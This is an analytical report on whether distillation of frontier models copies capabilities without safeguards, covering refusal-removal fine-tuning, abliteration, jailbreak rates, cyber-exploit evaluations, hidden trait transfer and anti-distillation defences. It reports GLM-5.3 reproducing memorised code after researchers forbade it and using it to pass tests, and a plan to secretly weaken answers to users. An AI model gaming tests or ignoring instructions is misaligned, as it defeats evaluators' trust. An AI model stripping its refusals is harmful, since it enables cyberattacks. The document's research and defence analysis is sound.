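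Z.AI's other release that month is evidence against the safeguards having a large effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation should mainly affect post-training, and therefore the intermediate releases that improve an existing model. Limits on computing power should mainly affect the pretraining of new flagships. On that reasoning, the safeguards should have delayed GLM-5.4, which Z.AI built on its existing model of 750 billion parameters. But Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, and its new flagship was late instead. Z.AI may have trained GLM-5.4 on answers it collected before the safeguards improved, in which case the effect would appear only in later updates. For now, Z.AI seems more likely to be struggling to train a very large model than to have run out of Claude's answers.

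Reuters' report of a coming slowdown at Moonshot is even less useful for estimating how much capability distillation transfers, because the forecast is about access to chips. A person familiar with the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it loses all its overseas computing power.

### What would settle the question

An accused company could measure directly how much distillation helped by post-training the same base model twice, once with outputs from the American models and once without, and publishing both sets of scores. Companies routinely run comparisons like this to decide which data to keep, so Alibaba or Moonshot may already know the answer. Neither has much reason to publish it, because a large gain would support the accusations, and publishing even a small one would mean admitting that the company had used the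 outputs.

Anthropic could run a version of the experiment itself. It says it has identified the accounts, so it should have records of their prompts and Claude's answers. It could fine-tune an openly available Qwen or Kimi base model on those answers and compare the result with the same model trained on other data. The test would be imperfect, since Anthropic doesn't know how the companies filtered the answers or what other data they mixed in. But it would give a numerical estimate for a claim that currently has none, and an outside researcher could check the work without learning anything about Anthropic's customers beyond those exchanges. None of the public accusations has included such a test.

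The safeguards may eventually provide evidence too, if they affect some developers and not others. If distillation matters as much as the agencies think, companies that relied on Claude should fall behind similar companies that didn't. The gap should appear first in agentic programming and other skills they were copying, while their models' general knowledge keeps improving. If all Chinese developers slow down together, and new flagships are affected more than updates, the chip shortage is the better explanation.

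## Whether safeguards are copied along with capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that unauthorised distillation can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards against using Claude to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI made a narrower claim in September, warning, according to The Tribune, that someone could train a model on extracted reasoning without preserving the safeguards OpenAI applies to the answers users see. Neither company published a test of its claim. The claim is true almost by definition for some safeguards, but for others it depends on what the developer doing the distilling does with the data.

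### Safeguards outside the model

A leading lab protects the model it sells by checking who opens an account, monitoring what customers do, and running classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Distillation can't copy these protections because they aren't in the model's answers. If a classifier blocks a question about a pathogen, the customer gets an error message, and training on such messages would at most teach the student model to write them. A developer that wants a classifier has to build one, whether or not it uses distillation.

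External safeguards still affect the student indirectly by limiting what a distiller can collect. According to Anthropic, they led a developer resembling Zhipu (Z.ai) to give up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills. But a classifier only protects material it flags as dangerous. Finding a bug to fix it takes much the same understanding as finding one to exploit it. A distiller can collect ordinary programming answers in bulk, so its student could become much better at attacking software without having seen many attacks.

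GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai (Zhipu) released in August 2026, may have gained its cyber capabilities through distillation. Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, says that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. But Anthropic said in an October post that Zhipu had extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Z.ai also says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that all the gains came from post-training. Developers usually introduce distilled data at that stage, so Z.ai's account is consistent with Anthropic's but doesn't confirm it.

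### Refusals as training data

A model's own refusals are text, unlike a classifier. When Claude declines a request, it writes a few sentences explaining why, and a student model can learn from them the same way it learns from a working program Claude writes.

Some evidence suggests that student models pick up a teacher's caution. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT, and these imitators learned its style but few of its facts. When given prompts that tend to draw out abusive text, they produced significantly less of it than their base models. The researchers concluded that the imitators had inherited ChatGPT's guidelines on toxic language, although nobody had tried to copy them.

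A distiller in 2026 is much less likely to copy refusals by accident. The campaigns that Anthropic described mostly sought programming, tool use and reasoning, and models rarely refuse tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet. The distiller also has good reason to delete any refusals, because they look like failed attempts at the task. The resulting dataset can contain a million helpful answers and almost no refusals. The student would then have to learn to refuse from the distiller's own safety training.

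OpenAI's concern about extracted reasoning is one case of capabilities being copied without safeguards. OpenAI avoids training hidden reasoning to follow its policies, so reasoning traces may contain dangerous material that the final answers leave out. A smaller developer that trains its model only on the traces would copy that material without the refusals.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

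Leaving refusals out of the data can weaken refusals the student already had, as well as fail to teach new ones. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* by fine-tuning models on ordinary data, such as Stanford's Alpaca examples, as well as on harmful examples. They deliberately removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API.

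| Model | Harmful answers before Alpaca | Harmful answers after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |

The percentages are the share of harmful test requests that the model fully answered. Alpaca is a distillation dataset, so the result directly shows that training on another model's harmless answers can damage a student's safeguards. This is probably because Alpaca almost always rewards the student for complying, and nothing in the data counteracts this.

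Reasoning traces seem to have a similar effect. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with the safety-trained models it had started from, and found the distilled ones less safe. It also found R1's reasoning more worrying than its final answers, which gives some support to OpenAI's argument about extracted traces. But R1 was itself less safe than OpenAI's o3-mini in these tests, so the study covers students of a teacher with weak safeguards, while Anthropic's claim is about students of a teacher with strong ones.

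Repairing the damage appears to take little training data. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples improved their safety scores by 40% on average and reduced their reasoning scores by 1.1%. DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning in those examples, guided by safety policies. So even a teacher model with weak safeguards can pass on safe behavior if the developer prompts it for that behavior and trains the student on the output.

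The order of training matters too. Qi and Zhou studied fine-tuning of finished models that already refuse harmful requests. A follower such as Alibaba or Moonshot trains its own base model and can add distilled answers early in post-training, before it teaches the model to refuse anything. The model would then have few refusals to erode, and the later safety training would determine how the released model behaves. A follower that adds distilled data just before release runs a greater risk of releasing a model with weakened refusals, unless it repeats its safety training or at least its safety tests.

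### Why hidden traits rarely cross between companies

Even if the training data contains no visible refusals, a teacher model might pass on its character in less obvious ways. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that this can happen, but mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything other than numbers from the output and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, though the lists never mentioned owls.

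Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers used a teacher that had become hostile and deceptive after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output and trained students on the rest. The students gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of neutral questions, while the original model gave almost none.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not give Alibaba's Qwen2.5 a preference for owls. This suggests that the numbers don't contain hidden information about owls that any model could decode. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters.

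Suppose that teacher and student start from the same parameters, θ, and that a little extra training moved the teacher to θ + d. The change d is what makes it love owls. On some input, let J be the table that gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on each output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J d. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

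s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the dot product of the two changes:

s · d = η |J d|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the two outputs differ. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers, but only because both models started from θ. A student with other parameters has a different J, so the change that produces a love of owls in the teacher may have no recognisable effect on the student. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, but only for small steps, so the proof explains their experiments without guaranteeing the result of a full training run.

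As far as anyone outside the companies knows, Claude, GPT, Qwen and Kimi have different base models. A smaller developer that trains its model on Claude's answers about spreadsheets therefore can't expect the model to pick up Claude's reluctance to help with weapons, and the model is also unlikely to pick up a hidden flaw. It would learn either trait only if that trait appeared in the answers themselves.

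Hidden transfer is more plausible within one company. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so if Z.ai used the older model to generate training data for the newer one, that data could have passed on traits that no filter would catch. The same could happen when someone downloads an open-weight model and trains one copy on another copy's output.

### What government evaluators found

The most careful public tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the American standards agency NIST that is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2025, CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The American models it tested for comparison complied with 8%.

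Z.ai's model did better the following year. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even when they were combined with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It also resisted every publicly available attempt to hijack it through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents.

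These refusals stopped when the request looked like ordinary technical work. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, a test in which a model receives a known flaw in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine and tries to build a working attack. A user who wants an attack can therefore get the model to try by not mentioning a victim.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute got a similar result with Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The table combines the scores from the two assessments. ExploitBench awards points for each stage of an attack, and CTF-Archive is a collection of hacking puzzles.

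| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 32%, estimated from part of the test |

The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a slightly higher ExploitBench score of 24%, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. Larger differences are more informative. Kimi K3 ran code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20.

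In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no one defending it and contained a deliberate way in, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if it already had a foothold.

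According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's general ability was about eight months behind the US frontier. UK AISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude models released four to seven months earlier. The UK finding is useful corroboration because CAISI's duties include promoting American technology abroad, while UK AISI has less of a stake in the result.

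### GLM-5.3

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026 and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. It put the model about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete ExploitBench attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. It limited access to Mythos to defenders it trusted, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3.

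Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the Chinese model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios and saw no refusals, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model completed three of them at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

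Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after researchers forbade it to, and used that code to reach correct answers. In tests without this rule, remembered code played some part in about 80% of the successful bug-finding runs that Irregular reviewed, so tests based on public software may exaggerate how well the model finds new flaws. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on remembered code, so this isn't a sign of distillation.

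### Whether distillation caused the weak safeguards

These evaluations establish that capable Chinese models have weaker protections than their American competitors, but not why. CAISI tested the public versions of the American models with their external safeguards on, including any classifiers their developers had added. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the model's only protections were those Z.ai had trained into it. This is a fair way to compare what a malicious user can get hold of, but a poor way to compare what the models have learned. The same is true of Anthropic's comparison between GLM-5.3 and "safeguarded" Claude models.

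In its capability tests, CAISI turned off the American models' external safeguards but left their trained refusals in place, so the scores help separate the effects of the two. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still scored about twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploit development, so their trained refusals evidently didn't prevent much of the work. A student model that copied Opus 4.8's behavior perfectly, including its refusals, would probably also build exploits when given an ExploitBench task. GLM-5.2's failure to refuse is therefore weak evidence that distillation removed anything.

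A follower's own decisions could account for much of the difference. Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Anthropic could still get past the released model's controls with simple techniques. Z.ai could have trained for longer or kept the weights private, whether or not it had used Claude's answers. The improvement from DeepSeek's R1 to GLM-5.2, which was harder to jailbreak, also suggests that a developer's decisions matter. Anthropic accuses both companies of distilling Claude and, if it is right, the improvement didn't come from avoiding distillation.

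Even a follower that trained its model carefully couldn't stop others from removing its safeguards once the weights were public. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared models' internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. They found that in 13 open chat models, including ones from Meta and Google, refusal depended largely on a single pattern in that activity. Altering the weights to suppress the pattern removed most refusals with little effect on other abilities.

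Engineers call the technique abliteration. Anthropic used it on GLM-5.3. According to Kumari, the altered model refused less but still did most of its normal tasks. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Abliteration requires access to the weights, and it works on an honestly trained open-weight model as well as on a distilled one. A developer that distilled Claude but kept its model behind an API could add its own classifiers. Anthropic acknowledges part of this in its February post, where it says the risk multiplies if developers release distilled models openly. Releasing the weights of any equally capable model would create much the same danger.

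Distillation may still matter by making the capability available sooner. If Z.ai learned to build exploits from American models, as Anthropic says, distillation helped create the dangerous model even if it didn't affect the model's refusals. But the evidence for this claim about capability is thin. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but this doesn't show which of GLM-5.2's skills, if any, came from those models.

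### An experiment that would isolate distillation

To find out how distillation affects safeguards, researchers would have to train several students from the same base model and change only the training data. They could use the same prompts and the same amount of text for each student, and include some harmful requests among the prompts so that a teacher with safeguards would have something to refuse.

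| Student | Training data | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answers from people or the base model, with no outside teacher | The starting point |
| B | A guarded teacher's answers, including its refusals | Whether refusals transfer |
| C | The same teacher's answers, with refusals removed | The effect of filtering |
| D | An unguarded teacher's answers to the same prompts | Whether the teacher's conduct matters |

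The researchers would then test each student without any external classifiers, on both blunt malicious requests and technical tasks like those in ExploitBench. Suppose, hypothetically, that A refused 50% of harmful requests, B 80% and C 30%. Distillation would then have improved the student's safeguards when the follower kept the refusals (B) and weakened them when it didn't (C). If A and C both refused 30%, the loss would come from training on helpful answers, whatever their source, and Anthropic's claim would apply no more to distilled models than to others.

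A second round should give all four students identical safety training and repeat the tests. This comparison matters more for companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot, which do their own post-training after collecting a teacher's answers. If the four students ended up equally safe, weak safeguards in a released model would result from the follower's choices. If student C remained worse after the same training, Anthropic would have evidence that unauthorised distillation leaves lasting damage.

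The existing studies cover only parts of this design. Qi and colleagues trained on harmless answers but had no matched model trained without a teacher for comparison. Zhou and colleagues compared distilled models with the originals, but their teacher was R1. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, which would help in comparing them, but Z.ai hasn't published the training data for either, and Anthropic and Graphistry between them suspect distillation in both.

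## Whether providers can stop distillation through their own controls

A provider can limit who gets answers from its model, how many they get and what the answers contain, but it can't stop customers from training on answers they already have. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened all of these limits in 2026, and in October Anthropic reported that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning than before. That figure has not been independently audited, and it covers only reasoning, which is one of the things a distiller can use.

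### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic refuses customers in China. In February 2026 it said it had also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited those routes. OpenAI strengthened its sign-up controls after the July campaign that it linked to people at Moonshot, according to The Tribune.

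These controls also burden honest customers. A student or a two-person startup has less paperwork to show than a bank, and the regional block shuts out every Chinese developer who wants Claude for ordinary work. The checks are also weak against proxy resellers, whose business is to supply accounts that pass them. Anthropic admits that when it bans one of a reseller's accounts, another takes its place. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of every kind, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The 24,000 accounts in its first distillation report would be less than 2% of that total. Bans are routine for Anthropic, and resellers can absorb them as long as replacement accounts are cheap.

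### Finding campaigns

Distillers' requests often look harmless one at a time. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many real analysts would write such a prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much less likely to have an innocent explanation. Anthropic therefore compares requests across accounts and looks for repetition, narrow subject matter, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions whose traffic is out of proportion to their price.

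Anthropic sometimes bans the accounts in a campaign less than two hours after it starts, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French report on Anthropic's October measures. Two hours is still long enough to collect useful data. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges between May and July average about 137,000 every two hours, and the s1 project needed only 1,000 examples. Traffic has to build up before it looks unusual, so this kind of detection always lets some data through.

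Legitimate customers can also fit the pattern. A company that sorts a million complaints sends nearly the same prompt a million times, and a university testing a new benchmark may open an account and use its full allowance the same day. Anthropic could ask such customers what they are doing before banning them, but a two-hour response leaves little time for that.

Each company sees only the requests that reach its own models, so the leading labs also exchange indicators, the technical details that let another company recognise the same operators. OpenAI shared its findings from July with the Frontier Model Forum and with government channels, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic sends indicators to other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing indicators makes it harder for a distiller to move from Claude to GPT after a ban. But if Anthropic wrongly flags a customer and passes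 on the details, its competitors may shut out that customer too, and the customer may never learn why.

Sharing works only as well as the least careful company that sells access. Customers can use Claude and GPT through cloud platforms as well as directly from the labs. In September, OpenAI was still working to extend the protections on its own products to the versions its partners host.

### Keeping the reasoning out of reach

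OpenAI, Anthropic and Google protect reasoning traces most heavily and show users only a summary. But a model needs its full reasoning to continue a long task, and providers would rather not store it all. Anthropic's API therefore sends the reasoning to the developer's software as an encrypted block, which the software cannot read but returns with the next request.

In the summer of 2026, researchers showed that protected reasoning from all three companies could be recovered, and the companies have since fixed the weaknesses the researchers reported. OpenAI closed a gap that could have exposed one user's encrypted reasoning to another, and strengthened the separation between users, organisations and model families. It also added checks that withhold an answer if it might reveal hidden reasoning. It still has to add more checks on what software tools return to the model.

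Anthropic describes its main change in *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers. The API now checks that each encrypted reasoning block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. On Claude Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, this applies only to API accounts created since 31 August, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts. Several of the newest models also accept a block only from the account that created it or a linked one. This also protects privacy, because someone who shares a transcript no longer risks exposing what the reasoning contained.

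The change broke some legitimate software. Developers may edit the earlier part of a conversation to shorten it, insert reminders, or give the model new tools partway through. Anthropic built replacements for the common cases, but developers had to rework their programs to use them. Developers who aren't ready can tell the API to discard the affected reasoning, and the model then continues without it. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which the developer pays for. Developers who leave the conversation unedited save some money because the API can reuse more of what it has already processed.

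Encrypting a model's reasoning traces does not protect the summaries and answers that providers still show. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that these can be nearly as useful to a student model as the full traces, once the student has had further training. Their students had no more than 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a model the size of Kimi K3. But the difficulty they identify is general, because removing detail to hinder distillers also makes answers less useful to customers. For example, a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, as a distiller does.

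### Blocking requests, including the wrong ones

Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that looks for and blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It covers Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Less capable Claude models may not have it, but they are also less attractive to copy. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1% and calls the system "roughly as robust" as the one that stops Claude from helping to build bioweapons, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

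At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier would block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. The share of blocked requests that are legitimate depends on how common distillation is. The table uses an illustrative figure of 95% for the share of distillation attempts the classifier catches.

| Extraction attempts per million requests | Attempts blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
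|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |

Outsiders can't tell which row is closest to Claude's real traffic. The effect of errors also depends on how many requests a job takes. A programming agent may send 200 requests to finish one task. If errors were random and occurred at the full 0.1% rate, about 18% of such tasks would have at least one request wrongly blocked. In practice, the errors probably cluster, so most customers would never see one, while someone who studies how models reason, or a teacher who keeps asking for full working, might see many.

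Anthropic limits the usage of persistent abusers. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive. Suppose an answer costs 7.5 cents and a blocked request half a cent. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, a distiller pays for 99 blocked requests per answer, which raises the price of each answer from 7.5 cents to 57 cents. Even then, 100,000 answers would cost only $57,000, which Alibaba could easily afford.

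Honest customers also pay the charge when the classifier blocks them by mistake, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out. The charge is only half a cent, but paying for an undeserved refusal is still annoying. Anthropic could make this fairer by refunding customers who successfully challenge a block.

### What Anthropic's October figures measure

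Anthropic says distillers now extract 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens from Claude. Some reduction is plausible, because Anthropic had fixed known weaknesses as well as adding filters. The company also says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $25 per million, each trillion output tokens would bring in $25 million, so Anthropic gave up substantial revenue, although input tokens cost less and resellers may not have paid full price.

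Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices, so its measurement may overstate how much extraction has fallen. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 units of reasoning and Anthropic noticed 80, and that they now extract 20 and it notices 2. Anthropic would measure a fall of 97.5%, while the real fall would be 80%. Such an overstatement is quite likely, because better controls push distillers towards methods that are harder to detect.

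Even if the figure is accurate, followers may have lost less than 90% to 99% of the benefit. After a 99% fall, a campaign as large as Alibaba's would still yield enough data for a typical fine-tuning dataset. Followers can also collect Claude's finished answers, grades and tasks instead of its reasoning, or use another provider. The only outside sign so far that the controls are hindering any developer is the late release of GLM-5.5, which one anonymous source blamed partly on safeguards.

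Anthropic says it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against its controls, according to KultureGeek, and that it doesn't know how long they will remain effective against new techniques, according to Clubic.

### Answers that teach less

A provider could also try to sell answers that help the customer but are of little use for training a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach by changing how the teacher model picks each token of its reasoning.

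The provider doesn't know what student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. It measures the proxy's loss, ℓ, on a chosen task, such as solving mathematics problems, where a higher loss is worse. Ideally, the provider would train the proxy on each token the teacher might generate next and see which ones raise the loss. That is far too slow, because the provider would have to rerun the whole test for each of many thousands of possible tokens.

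Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a very small training step, the effect of a token x on the loss is proportional to

Δ(x) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(x; θ)

Here θ is the proxy's parameters, and p(x; θ) is the probability the proxy gives to the token x. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and ∇log p is the direction in which training on x moves the parameters. If the two point the same way, training on x makes the proxy worse.

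A dot product is the same in either order. So Δ(x) also measures how much likelier x becomes when the provider nudges the proxy in the harmful direction, ∇ℓ. The provider can calculate ∇ℓ once, make a slightly damaged copy of the proxy, and compare the copy with the original:

Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

where ε is a very small number. One run of each proxy gives the score of every possible token at once. Tokens that the damaged copy favours get positive scores. The teacher then picks x with a probability proportional to

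exp( log p_T(x) / τ + λ Δ̂(x) )

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. With some invented numbers and a temperature of 1, the effect looks like this:

| Next token | Score Δ̂ | λ = 0 (no defence) | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | −1 | 60% | 48.6% | 10.1% |
| then | +1 | 35% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| giraffe | +3 | 5% | 9.0% | 46.1% |

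A weak defence mostly swaps one acceptable word for another. A strong one fills the reasoning with giraffes.

Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The teacher still solved 70% of the problems while writing traces that left the student worse than before distillation. When they instead raised the teacher's temperature until its traces were equally useless to the student, its accuracy fell to 20%. The defence worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, which matters because a real provider would have to guess the student's family. It needs two extra runs of the proxy for every token. That would nearly double the computation in this experiment, but it would add little for a teacher with hundreds of billions of parameters, if such a small proxy still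 worked.

Researchers have since found that accuracy alone overstates the quality of what customers receive. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical text, meaningless tokens and loops of repeated words. Users notice these defects, and distillers can too. The paper proposes changing only the few sentences that matter most to a reasoning trace's conclusion. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of any such defence must check whether the reasoning is fluent and usable, as well as whether the final answer is right.

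Providers can also rewrite the trace after the teacher has finished it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), students trained on rewritten traces scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is close to what guessing would score. A version that replaced only 30 tokens in each trace had little effect, and the researchers suspect that 30 were too few.

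These results describe students immediately after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues then trained theirs with reinforcement learning, as a serious follower would. They tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths on a student with half a billion parameters. The weakest setting reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, the middle one by 30%, and the strongest by 86%. The two weaker settings hurt the student at first, but after reinforcement learning it did almost as well as a student trained on clean traces, and better than one that had never been distilled. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student. They think even a 10% loss in the teacher's performance would probably be too much for a commercial product.

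The student model was tiny, and a defence designed with reinforcement learning in mind might do better. But the evidence published so far gives providers little reason to deploy antidistillation sampling. The leading labs have also largely avoided distillation from visible reasoning traces by hiding them. The method would be most useful to a provider that wanted to show its reasoning again. With their traces hidden, Anthropic or OpenAI would have to apply it to summaries and finished answers, which are the text customers pay for.

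### Marking answers to prove copying later

A watermark could provide evidence of distillation, but it doesn't prevent it. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into green and red halves at each position. The teacher picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would, which readers don't notice. Text from any other source is green about half the time. A student trained on enough watermarked text picks up some of the teacher's preference for green tokens, because fine-tuning trains it to copy the teacher's choice of words.

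The provider can then collect text from the suspected student and count the green tokens. If there are G of them among n, the usual test statistic is

z = (G − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Suppose 52% of the student's tokens are green. In 1,000 tokens, z is about 1.3, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about one time in ten. In 10,000 tokens, z is 4, which would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. A preference too weak to notice by reading therefore becomes strong evidence over the length of a long report. The tester must leave out repeated phrases to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

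A fingerprint works similarly but uses something more specific, such as an unusual, harmless answer to a question that almost nobody would ask. If a competitor's model gives the same answer, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Either mark would provide evidence that OpenAI's first accusation against DeepSeek lacked, by showing that the student had a feature that could only have come from the teacher. But a student could also pick up a watermark from chatbot text on the web, without its developer ever querying the teacher. A provider could address this by giving each account its own watermark key. If a student favoured the green tokens of only a few hundred banned accounts, that would be very hard to explain as contamination from the web.

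Watermarks also have drawbacks. The bias towards green tokens slightly distorts the teacher's choice of words. Code and mathematics, the subjects distillers want most, leave little room for a watermark because often only one token is correct. Reinforcement learning may also weaken the watermark, since the student then learns from its own text. To convince outsiders, a provider would have to show a neutral expert the key and the test. None of the accusers has publicly cited a watermark as evidence.

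### Weakening answers in secret

The American agencies' September advisory recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the distiller gains less. A visible block shows distillers that the provider has noticed them, whereas slightly worse answers may spoil a training set they have already paid for.

Anthropic announced something similar when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests and safeguards. The model would give less effective help with requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to build a pretraining system or design an AI chip, and Anthropic would not tell the customer. Anthropic planned to do this by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, and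 expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

These hidden limits were not aimed at distillation, since the system card lists the safeguards against distillation among the visible ones. Anthropic also walked the policy back after an outcry from researchers, according to Willison. The agencies' recommendation appears in the first version of their advisory, but the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn were blocks, bans, charges and repairs, with no mention of deliberately worse answers.

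Anthropic could alter Claude's responses to suspected distillers without telling them if it wanted to. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a system that automatically adds instructions to Claude's prompt when a classifier suspects that a user is trying to produce spam or malware. Under Anthropic's new rules for encrypted reasoning, if a request includes reasoning from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning and continues without returning an error. Anthropic documents this publicly, so developers can find out what happened.

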